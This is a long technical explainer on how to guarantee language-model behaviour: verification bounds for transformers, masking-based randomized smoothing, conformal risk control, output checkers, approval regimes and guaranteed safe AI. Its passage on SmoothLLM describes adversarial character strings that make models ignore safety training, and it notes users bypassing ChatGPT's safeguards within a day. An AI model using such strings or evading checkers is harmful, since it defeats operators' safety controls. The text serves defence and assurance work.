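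The ranges become too wide because interval propagation does not track how the numbers depend on one another. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes y₁ + y₂. The result is always 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation gives y₁ and y₂ a range of −2 to 2 each, then treats them as independent and gives their sum a range of −4 to 4.

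These errors multiply with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a tighter method with a version that used intervals for some of the inner layers of small image classifiers. Using intervals changed the final bounds by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

The tighter method, *CROWN*, expresses bounds as linear functions of the original input, so it gives 2x₁ in the example above. It still has to approximate every operation that isn't linear. One such operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For an input x between −1 and 1, CROWN bounds ReLU from above by the line (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the bound allows values up to 0.5.

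Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies a query by a key, and both can change. Suppose the query q and the key k are numbers between 0 and 2. Their product is at most 2q and also at most 2k. At q = 0.5 and k = 1.5, the product is 0.75, while 2q is 1 and 2k is 3. Swapping the values makes 2k the tighter bound. Using the smaller bound at every point would be tightest, but the resulting bound is no longer linear, and the number of cases grows exponentially as it is carried through the network.

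In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) rewrite the smaller of the two bounds as 2q − ReLU(2q − 2k). Verifiers already have good linear approximations for ReLU, so they can choose or optimise a bound for each product, whereas an earlier method always used the same one. In 1,400 tasks on ten sentiment classifiers, the largest of them TinyBERT, the new method was more precise on most tasks but somewhat slower.

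In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) tighten the bound on the step that turns attention scores into weights. If the verifier knows only a range for each score, the worst case puts every score at one end of its range. With 100 scores there are 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations, but sorting the values that the weights multiply leaves only about a hundred to check. They also prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the ranges alone, so any further improvement has to use information about how the scores move together. Their tests used small attention models that classify images.

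When the bounds are too loose to decide, a complete verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a given ReLU is on and one where it is off, and computes new bounds for each. Repeated splitting eventually gives an answer, but the number of cases can double with every split. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Memory is another limit, because standard tools have to fit the network's weights and the bounds on one GPU.

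### The largest transformers verified so far

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is the largest language model for which researchers have reported a check of this kind on the output. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed TBIK, say in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that they know of no earlier check at that size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 13,000 times as many parameters.

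The method writes each number as a polynomial in shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Queries and keys depend on the same unknowns, so their product preserves the relationship between them. The method also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the three minimums add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token leads by 0.2.

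Zhang and colleagues first certified which token receives the most attention inside the model. They let every number in every token's input vector move by up to a stated radius. The last column gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, so no sound method should certify a larger share.

| Model and layer | Radius | Polynomial method | CROWN | Intervals | No counterexample found |
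|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

The polynomial method comes close to the limit in the first two rows and falls well short of it in the others. Each sample took about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

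In a test of GPT-2 small on 50 texts at a radius of 0.002, the chosen next token provably stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates in 45 texts, but ahead of every other token in the vocabulary in only 20.

The method approximates the network near the prompt, so a strict proof needs a guaranteed limit on the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for such a limit, but in practice they estimate the error from samples and, for GPT-2, double the estimate, so the resulting certificates are not strict proofs. A search over 450 combinations of text and radius found no case where this approach gave a false certificate, which is good evidence that it is reliable. On a small four-layer model, the strict limit was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

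The radius is a bigger problem for anyone concerned with changes in wording. Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified set therefore contains only the original prompt and nearby vectors that no user can type.

They also tested a region that does contain rewordings. It encloses five paraphrases with the same number of tokens, along with every mixture of the five. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, one attention head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of the certified cases, and the other in 0% to 57%. These results cover only attention, not the model's answer. An operator interested in those five paraphrases could get a stronger result by running the model on all five, because the rest of the region again consists of vectors that correspond to no text.

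Strict proofs are possible for somewhat larger models if the claim is narrow enough. Jones used interval arithmetic to prove that the feedback loop of averaged tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B has an eight-step cycle that attracts nearby states. The proof assumes a fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover rewording.

### Voting over randomly masked prompts

*Randomized smoothing* certifies the result of a vote among the model's answers, without changing the network. Zhou and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues (2019) with the method and Zeng and colleagues (2023) with a version that masks parts of the prompt. In the masking version, the operator keeps k of the prompt's n tokens at random, replaces the rest with a mask symbol and asks the model for an answer. The operator repeats this many times and takes the most common answer.

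The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose someone replaces r of the n tokens. Whenever the kept tokens include none of the replaced ones, the original and altered prompts look identical after masking, so the model treats them alike. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the kept tokens, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid every replaced token. The remaining share is

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

Only these votes can change, so no answer's share can rise or fall by more than Δ. An answer with a share above ½ + Δ keeps its majority whatever the replacements are.

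For n = 100, k = 10 and r = 3, the ratio is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 0.7265, so Δ is 0.2735. The winning answer needs more than 77.35% of the votes. The table gives the required share for other values, with n = 100 throughout.

| Tokens kept | 1 replaced | 3 replaced | 5 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.0% | 64.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 77.3% | 91.6% |
| 30 | 80.0% | Impossible | Impossible |

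Keeping fewer tokens strengthens the guarantee but hides more of the prompt. With ten tokens kept out of 100, each word appears in 10% of the masked prompts, and any two words appear together in fewer than 1%. If the answer depends on the word "not", 90% of the votes come from prompts that don't show it. The method therefore suits tasks in which many words indicate the same answer, such as sorting news articles by topic. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that a smoothed model can perform no better than the original model does on average on altered prompts.

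The certificate also covers changes that reverse a message's meaning. "My parcel has now arrived" and "My parcel has not arrived" differ by one word. If that word is one token and the certificate allows one replaced token, it proves that the model gives both customers the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them. An operator who wants the certificate to cover only harmless changes has to restrict the allowed replacements. *CluCERT* (2025) does this with random word substitutions, using 1,000 altered versions of each input. Its tests covered film reviews, news topics and school mathematics, with ChatGPT-3.5 used for the mathematics. It reports *certified accuracy*, defined as the share of inputs whose certified radius is at least a given size.

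Nobody can run every mask, because there are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 of 100 tokens. The operator has to estimate the vote share from a sample and allow for bad luck. If an answer wins a share p̂ of N random masks, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that its true share is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/α) / 2N )

except with probability α. For α = 0.1%, the winning answer in the example needs 96.0% of the votes in a sample of 100, 83.2% in a sample of 1,000, and 79.2% in a sample of 10,000. An operator who issues 10,000 such certificates should expect up to ten of them to be wrong.

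The vote that users see is also based on a sample of masks. Suppose an answer's true share over all masks is 80%. Three replacements could reduce that share to as low as 52.65%, which is still a majority. But at that share, a vote over 1,000 random masks would return the answer only about 95% of the time.

Fixed groups avoid both kinds of sampling error. The operator divides the 100 tokens into ten groups of ten and runs the model once on each group with the other tokens masked. Three replaced tokens can affect at most three of the ten votes, so an answer with nine votes keeps at least six, which is a majority. This certificate is exact, but it requires each run to be exactly repeatable. The random version allows repeated runs to give different answers, provided that a given masked prompt always has the same probability of each answer. If that probability changes with the load, the guarantee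 fails.

### Certificates that rest on an assumption

Some certificates are calculated correctly from an assumption that nobody has proved. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a defence against strings of characters added to a prompt to make a model ignore its safety training. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its certificate assumes *k-instability*, meaning that the added string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed.

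Let α be the chance that a random alteration changes at least k characters of the string. The copies are altered independently, so the string fails in a majority of them with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs over every t greater than N/2. Suppose the prompt has 100 characters, 20 of them in the string, and each of 11 copies has 10 randomly chosen characters changed. The chance α comes from counting how many of the ten fall within the string.

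| Value of k | α for one copy | Guarantee for the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.637 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.05% |

The arithmetic is right in both rows, but the guarantee depends almost entirely on k. An operator can estimate k for known strings, but the certificate is supposed to cover unknown ones, and their k could be larger.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the condition with a weaker one, (k, ε)-instability, which allows the string to keep working after up to a share ε of alterations with at least k changes. With k = 2 and ε = 5%, the chance for one copy falls from 0.637 to 0.605, and the guarantee for the vote falls from 83% to 76%. The weaker condition is more plausible, but the operator now has to justify two unproven numbers, k and ε.

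Zhou and colleagues instead make an assumption about the changes to the prompt. Their certificates cover random typing errors, markup and formatting, and promise that the answer stays right for at least a stated share of the altered prompts. The margin has to exceed the average loss caused by the alterations plus an allowance for their spread. In its simplest form, which uses Chebyshev's inequality, the condition is

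m > μ + √(V/φ)

where μ is the average loss of margin, V is the variance of the loss and φ is the share of altered prompts that may fail. With μ = 0.5, V = 0.25 and φ = 0.1, the margin has to exceed 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08. Debiasing, their method of subtracting the average shift, lowers the requirement by reducing μ. If it removed the average loss completely and left the variance alone, a margin of 1.58 would be enough.

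The table shows the share of examples that could be certified with φ = 0.1, averaged over classification tasks where the first token is the answer.

| Model | Formatting, original model | Formatting, after debiasing | Text changes, original model | Text changes, after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

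Altered versions of certified prompts produced the right answer nearly 100% of the time, well above the guaranteed 90%. So the certificates held up in this test but are conservative, which explains the low percentages. They apply only if users' changes are like the random ones in the calculation. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who rephrases the whole question or searches for a wording that fails. In practice, for most tasks with more than two options, an operator also has to know the right answer to calculate the certificate.

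### Paraphrases, long answers and current models

No method in this section covers every paraphrase of a prompt. A verifier must be given the set of inputs as a list or a formula, and nobody has a formula that describes exactly the sentences that have a given meaning.

| Method | Rewordings covered | Length of answer | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every variant | Those on the list | Any | Any, if outputs repeat exactly |
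| Bounds through the network | None at the radii achieved on GPT-2 | One token | 124 million parameters for a sampled check of the output |
| Masking votes | A few replaced tokens | Short answers that can be counted | Any, at about 1,000 runs per prompt |
| SmoothLLM's formula | Unknown added strings, if k is right | Any response that a program can judge | Any |
| Certificates for random changes | Typing errors and formatting | Mainly one token | 7 to 8 billion parameters, with access to the weights |

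When ten of 100 tokens are kept, Δ exceeds one half at seven replacements, so a masking certificate can never cover more than six. Replacing tokens is also a narrow kind of rewording. Inserting one word near the start moves every later token to a new position, and a position-by-position comparison may count nearly all of them as replaced.

A long answer needs either one certificate for the whole text or one for every token. A verifier can certify the tokens in order. If the first token cannot change, every variant of the prompt continues with the same token, and the verifier can move on to the next. It must stop at the first token it can't certify. If each token had an independent 99% chance of being certifiable, only 37% of 100-token answers would have a certificate for every token.

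Voting is also hard to apply to long answers, because two runs rarely produce the same hundred words. The operator can take the vote on something shorter, such as the final number or whether a refund is due, and leave the rest of the text uncertified.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) goes further, though its guarantees cover poisoned training data rather than rewording. It uses an ensemble of models, each linked to a separate share of the training data, so a few poisoned examples can affect only a few votes. The paper certifies that the output stays the same for up to 25 tokens and avoids harmful responses for up to 60. The second kind of certificate requires prompting every model again at every token, so an ensemble of 100 models would need 6,000 runs for a 60-token answer. Later parts of the answers were easier to certify than earlier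 ones because the models tended to settle into stock phrases or refusals.

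## Guarantees for a whole system

An operator can guarantee some things about a whole system even when no one can prove the model's answers are stable. A statistical guarantee bounds how often the system fails, as long as future requests resemble those used to test it. A structural guarantee holds for every request because ordinary code controls what leaves the system, but it covers only properties that code can check.

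### Tested failure rates

The simplest statistical guarantee is a limit on the failure rate, based on a sample of requests. For example, 300 independent requests without a failure give an upper limit of about 1%. The test looks only at the system's outputs, so it counts failures whether they come from rounding, wording or missing knowledge.

The claim applies only to requests that arrive in the same way as the sample did. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that rate may no longer hold. Users can also look for failures on purpose. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around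 its safety measures within a day.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a system until its expected failure rate meets a target, rather than only measuring the failure rate of the system as it stands. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022).

The operator needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, such as the lowest confidence score at which the system will answer. The operator also needs n past requests with known right answers, and a loss for each one, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or none. If R(λ) is the average loss on those n requests, B the largest possible loss and α the target, the operator picks the lowest λ for which

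n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 999, B = 1 and a target of 5%, the condition becomes (wrong answers + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05. The system may therefore give at most 49 wrong answers, an observed risk of about 4.9%.

Suppose a hospital has 999 past requests to a dosing assistant, along with the doses its pharmacists judged right:

| Lowest score at which the assistant answers | Requests answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1)/1,000 |
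|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 930 | 83 | 8.4% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 61 | 6.2% |
| 0.85 | 790 | 49 | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 30 | 3.1% |

The hospital sets the threshold at 0.85. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next request, which the hospital has not seen and so counts as an error in case it is one. Even with that one included, there are at most 50 errors among the 1,000 requests. If the next request is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so its chance of being an error is at most 5%.

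The hospital chose the threshold without seeing the next request, so the proof needs one more step. The lowest threshold that would meet the target on all 1,000 requests, including the next one, can't be higher than 0.85, because 0.85 meets the target even if the next request goes wrong. Raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer, so 0.85 is at least as safe on the next request as that lowest threshold.

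The argument requires *exchangeable* requests, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. It doesn't require a deterministic model, but calibrating the assistant on an idle server and then using it at full load may violate exchangeability.

### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is a share of all requests, including those the assistant declined. Of the 790 answers in the example, 49 were wrong, so a nurse who sees only the answers faces an error rate of 6.2%.

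Conformal risk control can't directly limit that second rate, because raising the threshold can increase it. If one of ten answers is wrong and a higher threshold removes five right ones, the error rate among answers rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail almost completely for losses that can rise in this way. They fix this by replacing each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those for which adding one request barely changes how the chosen setting performs.

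The 5% is also an average over all the samples of past requests the hospital might have collected, because the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the new request (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose true risk is above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a system that outlines polyps in medical images, using 1,000 images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the risk averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of that spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

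A hospital that wants a guarantee about its own threshold can use a confidence limit instead. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit on the error rate among the answers given, and accept a threshold only if that limit is below the target. With a target error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the guarantee should fail in at most 5% of calibrations, but for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge it failed in 11% of 500 trials.

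Noise in the test data may explain some of the excess. Another likely cause is that Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed, so one lucky pass was enough to select a threshold that was too lenient. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids this by starting from the strictest threshold and stopping at the first one that fails.

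Very low targets need a lot of data. Even with no errors at all, the rule requires B/(n + 1) to be no larger than the target. Guaranteeing at most one wrong dose per 1,000 requests takes at least 999 past requests with no wrong doses, and guaranteeing at most one per million takes at least 999,999.

### When users or prompts change

A threshold that was safe for one group of users can be too lenient for another. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones from a third to a half. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials. They had defined hard questions as those on which the model's own confidence was low, which exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate exceeded the target in 31% of trials.

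Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions removed the violations under the original definition of difficulty and cut them to 2% under the other. Salem and colleagues tested another scheme with a threshold for each group and a fallback for small groups. It had no violations on the unshifted data, but answered only 48% of the questions instead of 85%. A single threshold set to answer 48% of the questions protected each group about as well, so most of the benefit came from answering less.

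A new prompt template can also break the guarantee. With a template that included an instruction to reason before answering, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the target. A more formal template had almost no effect. Recalibrating on the reasoning template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. An operator who rewords the system's standing instructions therefore has to recalibrate.

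Kotte moved thresholds between datasets on which the models' error rates were above the target. The thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers, and updating them after each answer didn't help. A monitor given the right answer to every request, including the declined ones, correctly withheld certification from all 16, but few operators get such complete feedback.

An operator who knows how different the new requests are can bound how much the guarantee weakens. The *total variation distance* between two populations is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. When the past requests are independent draws from one population and the new request comes from another, the expected loss can rise by at most B times that distance. If 10% of requests start coming from a ward with a new kind of patient, the distance is at most 0.1, so a 5% guarantee weakens to 15%. Angelopoulos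 and colleagues prove a more general bound that doesn't assume a single original population. It adds up a separate distance for each past request, so with 999 past requests, a distance of 0.001 for each is enough to make the bound useless.

Someone who searches for bad wordings causes a far larger shift, because a failure that is rare for any one wording becomes likely after many attempts. The operator can prepare for this by counting a past request as failed if it fails under any wording in a stated set, as Angelopoulos and colleagues propose for altered inputs. The 5% limit then applies to how often a request has at least one bad wording in that set. It doesn't cover wordings outside the set, and the assistant will have to decline more requests to meet it.

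### Long answers and chains of models

For long answers, some conformal methods split the text into separate claims and delete those with low scores. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that this often leaves the answer incomplete or unhelpful, because claims depend on one another. If another model rewrites the remaining claims into fluent text, it can add fabrications that have not been checked.

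Guarantees for single stages also don't necessarily guarantee the whole system. Suppose a small model answers 800 of 1,000 requests and gets 3% of them wrong, then passes the 200 hardest to a large model that gets 15% wrong. The system makes 24 + 30 = 54 errors, or 5.4%. Calculating that figure requires each stage's share of requests as well as its error rate. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that earlier methods don't measure how much each stage adds to the errors over all requests.

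### Constraints on the form of the output

*Grammar-constrained decoding* guarantees that an output follows a fixed format. Before the model chooses each token, the software finds every token that would break the format and sets its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. If the format requires a whole number after a field called `dose_mg`, the model can write only digits there. The guarantee holds for every prompt, however rounding changes the other logits. The main exception is an answer cut off by the output limit.

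Output can match the required format and still be false. A field for a whole number accepts 1,500 even when the correct value is 150. Kotte notes that requiring a system's output to match a fixed structure does not guarantee its quality. A wrong account number in the right field is also harder to notice than a garbled reply.

A narrow format can hide the model's uncertainty. The toy customer-service agent gives "ask for clarification" a probability of 14%. If the format allows only that action and "deny the request", the software rescales the two probabilities and "ask" rises to 88%. An operator who uses confidence scores to decide when to decline should therefore use the scores calculated before the constraint is applied. The format should also include a way to decline. Otherwise, a model asked for a dose will have to give one even when it has too little information.

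Telling a model to follow a format is much less reliable than enforcing it. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* describes tests in which researchers asked small models for an even or an odd number. Gemma3-4B did this almost perfectly, while SmolLM3-3B failed completely. Models larger than the 14 billion parameters tested may do better, but an instruction alone would still not guarantee that they comply.

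### Checkers and restricted actions

An independent checker is a program that inspects each output and blocks those that break a rule. If every output has to pass through it, the rule holds for all inputs, and proving this means analysing a few lines of code instead of billions of parameters. The checker must take its facts from a trusted source, though. If it compares a dose with the patient's weight as stated in the model's own answer, it can approve an unsafe dose when that weight is wrong.

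A second language model is a weaker checker. Suppose the main model makes a dangerous error on 1% of requests and the checking model fails on 1%. If their failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01% of requests. If the failures have a correlation of 0.3, the rate is

0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.31%

which is about 30 times as high. Since even different models often share errors, an operator should measure how often both fail and never simply multiply the two rates.

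Restricting what the system can do can limit the damage even from errors the checker wasn't designed to catch. A customer-service agent without permission to delete accounts can't delete one, however a customer words the request. Totals need limits as well as single actions. If the only limit is $100 per refund, a faulty agent can still pay out $50,000 in one day through 500 refunds, which a daily cap of $2,000 would prevent.

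Aviation engineers call such protection around a neural network a safety net. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient for all levels of risk. Formal proofs, monitoring during operation and limits on a system's design each meet only some of the requirements. Aviation sorts systems into five design assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Researchers have shown that machine learning can fit conventional aviation processes up to level C in selected cases, such as a system that recognises runway signs.

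### Abstention and human review

When a system declines a request, someone else has to deal with it. Kotte calculates the least that any method can decline. If the model is wrong on a share μ of requests and the operator wants at most a share α of the answers given to be wrong, the system has to decline at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all requests. Take 1,000 requests, of which the model gets 240 wrong, and a target of 10%. The 760 right answers have to make up at least 90% of the answers given, so the system can give at most 844 answers and has to decline the other 156.

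This minimum assumes a perfect confidence score, with which the system declines only requests it would have answered wrongly. With real scores, it also declines some it would have answered correctly. The table gives the minimum for a target of 10%. Kotte tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the table uses their average error rates.

| Task | Error rate | Least share declined |
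|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from text | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities questions from MMLU | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news reports | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Open factual questions | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Stronger models would have lower error rates and could decline less. The formula is still a useful test before calibration. If the operator receives 1,000 requests a day and has to send 156 to reviewers who spend five minutes on each, review takes 13 hours of work a day. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the operator has to test them together with the system and can't assume every reviewed answer is right.

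### A dosing assistant

Suppose a hospital adds a checker to its dosing assistant for an invented medicine. The permitted dose is 5 to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, never more than 500 milligrams, and at least six hours after the last one. The model reads the doctor's notes and fills in a single number. This code then decides what happens to it:

```python
def check(dose_mg, record):
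    if record.weight_kg is None or record.allergic:
        return "review"
    low = 5 * record.weight_kg
    high = min(10 * record.weight_kg, 500)
    if low <= dose_mg <= high and record.hours_since_last >= 6:
        return "release"
    return "review"
```

The code can return "release" in only one place, after it has compared the dose with both limits, so no released dose can exceed 10 milligrams per kilogram of the recorded weight or 500 milligrams in total. This holds for every wording of the notes, every batch and every GPU, even if the vendor replaces the model without notice.

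The rule cannot catch every wrong dose, as these cases for a child with a recorded weight of 20 kilograms show:

| Model's dose | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 mg | The model added a zero | Review |
| 150 mg | The dose is right | Release |
| 200 mg | The child really weighs 12 kg, so the limit should be 120 mg | Release, although the dose is too high |
| 100 mg | This infection needs 200 mg | Release, although the dose is too low |

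The guarantee also fails if the nurse can see a dose outside the checked field. For example, the assistant might put 150 in that field and write "give 1,500 mg" in an explanation beside it. To prevent this, the hospital has to display only the checked number or apply the same rule to every number in the text.

The checker also does not make the assistant stable. Two wordings of the same note could produce doses of 110 and 190 milligrams, and both would pass. The hospital could narrow the accepted range, or let ordinary code calculate the dose and use the model only to find the medicine and the diagnosis in the notes. The arithmetic would then be exact, but the model could still pick the wrong medicine.

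Conformal risk control can limit the errors that the rule misses. In the earlier example, the assistant gave 61 wrong doses at a threshold of 0.80. If the checker stops 12 of them, 49 remain, and the hospital can use that threshold instead of 0.85. A 5% rate of wrong doses would be far too high in practice. To meet a target of 0.1%, the system would have to release no wrong doses for the 999 past requests. The limit on wrong doses within the range depends on future patients resembling past ones, whereas the limit on the largest dose holds for any patient whose record is correct.

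### What approval regimes ask for

The main approval documents for such a system mostly require evidence that it works well enough under stated conditions, and none of them makes identical outputs the central requirement.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must also "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". On the most natural reading, this means that overall accuracy must stay steady, though individual answers may change. A model that changes 33 of 1,319 answers with the load, yet always scores about 94%, could meet that requirement. Another paragraph is stricter, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies".

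The article also allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A checker around an unstable model can therefore count towards compliance. Developers must declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum score. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties. They apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

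The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the agency opened a consultation in November 2025 on proposed guidance for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that EASA will extend it to generative AI later. Europe therefore has no complete set of rules yet for a language model in a cockpit. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

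In a 2026 summary, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Its list includes robustness testing, representative data, performance monitoring and control over the system's configuration. Repeatable outputs are not on the list, though they would make several of those items easier to check.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint document on machine learning called ARP6983 or ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software lacks. That description is too broad, because engineers can make a model's arithmetic repeatable. Sensitivity to small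 changes in the input is the harder problem for certification.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in functional safety, the field concerned with equipment that must prevent dangerous failures. It discusses both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The dosing checker is an example of the second. Because it is a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements that a product could be certified against.

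In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on planned changes to AI software for medical devices. The FDA can approve future updates in advance if the manufacturer describes what will change, how it will test the new version and what results it will accept. This offers a way to manage updates that would otherwise invalidate a calibrated threshold.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it asks for |
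|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted, with duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, kept up over time |
| EASA's AI framework | Proposed | Evidence of safe operation in a declared domain, including robustness tests |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Methods for developing and assuring machine-learning systems |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | No binding requirements |
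| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final version published in December 2024 | A plan for changes, with tests and limits agreed in advance |

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The dosing rule limits a number, but the hospital wants to prevent harm to patients. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want proofs that cover such harm. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

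For the invented medicine, the specification could be that its concentration in the blood never exceeds 20 milligrams per litre. In a simple world model, the concentration after a first dose, injected all at once, is the dose divided by the volume it spreads through. Suppose this volume is between 0.4 and 0.6 litres per kilogram, depending on the patient. For a child of 20 kilograms, the smallest volume is 8 litres, so the dose must not exceed 160 milligrams. The hospital's rule would have released 200 milligrams, which could raise the concentration to 25 milligrams per litre. Checking the rule against the world model therefore reveals a fault in the rule that no check of the code could have found.

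The verifier can check each output separately without analysing the language model, which avoids the scale problem that limits proofs about the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone can't show that it does. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory.

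Critics reply that nobody can verify the specification or the world model. A proof shows only that a mathematical conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the example, the proof assumes that no patient's volume lies outside the stated range and that none of the medicine remains from earlier doses. Only measurements on patients can support those assumptions, so the proof depends on the kind of evidence it was meant to replace. The specification has the same weakness, since a concentration that is safe for most children may harm one with kidney disease.

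The problem grows as the system is given more freedom. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a formal rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is accurate and understandable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research goals but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

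Advocates don't claim that the world model has to be complete. It can include its own uncertainty, as the range of volumes does, and it can allow people to behave in any of several ways and require safety in every case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that meets the specification according to the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

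(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula lets an engineer state how far to trust a proof, but it also shows how quickly the guarantee weakens over a long task, and someone still has to justify the value of ε.

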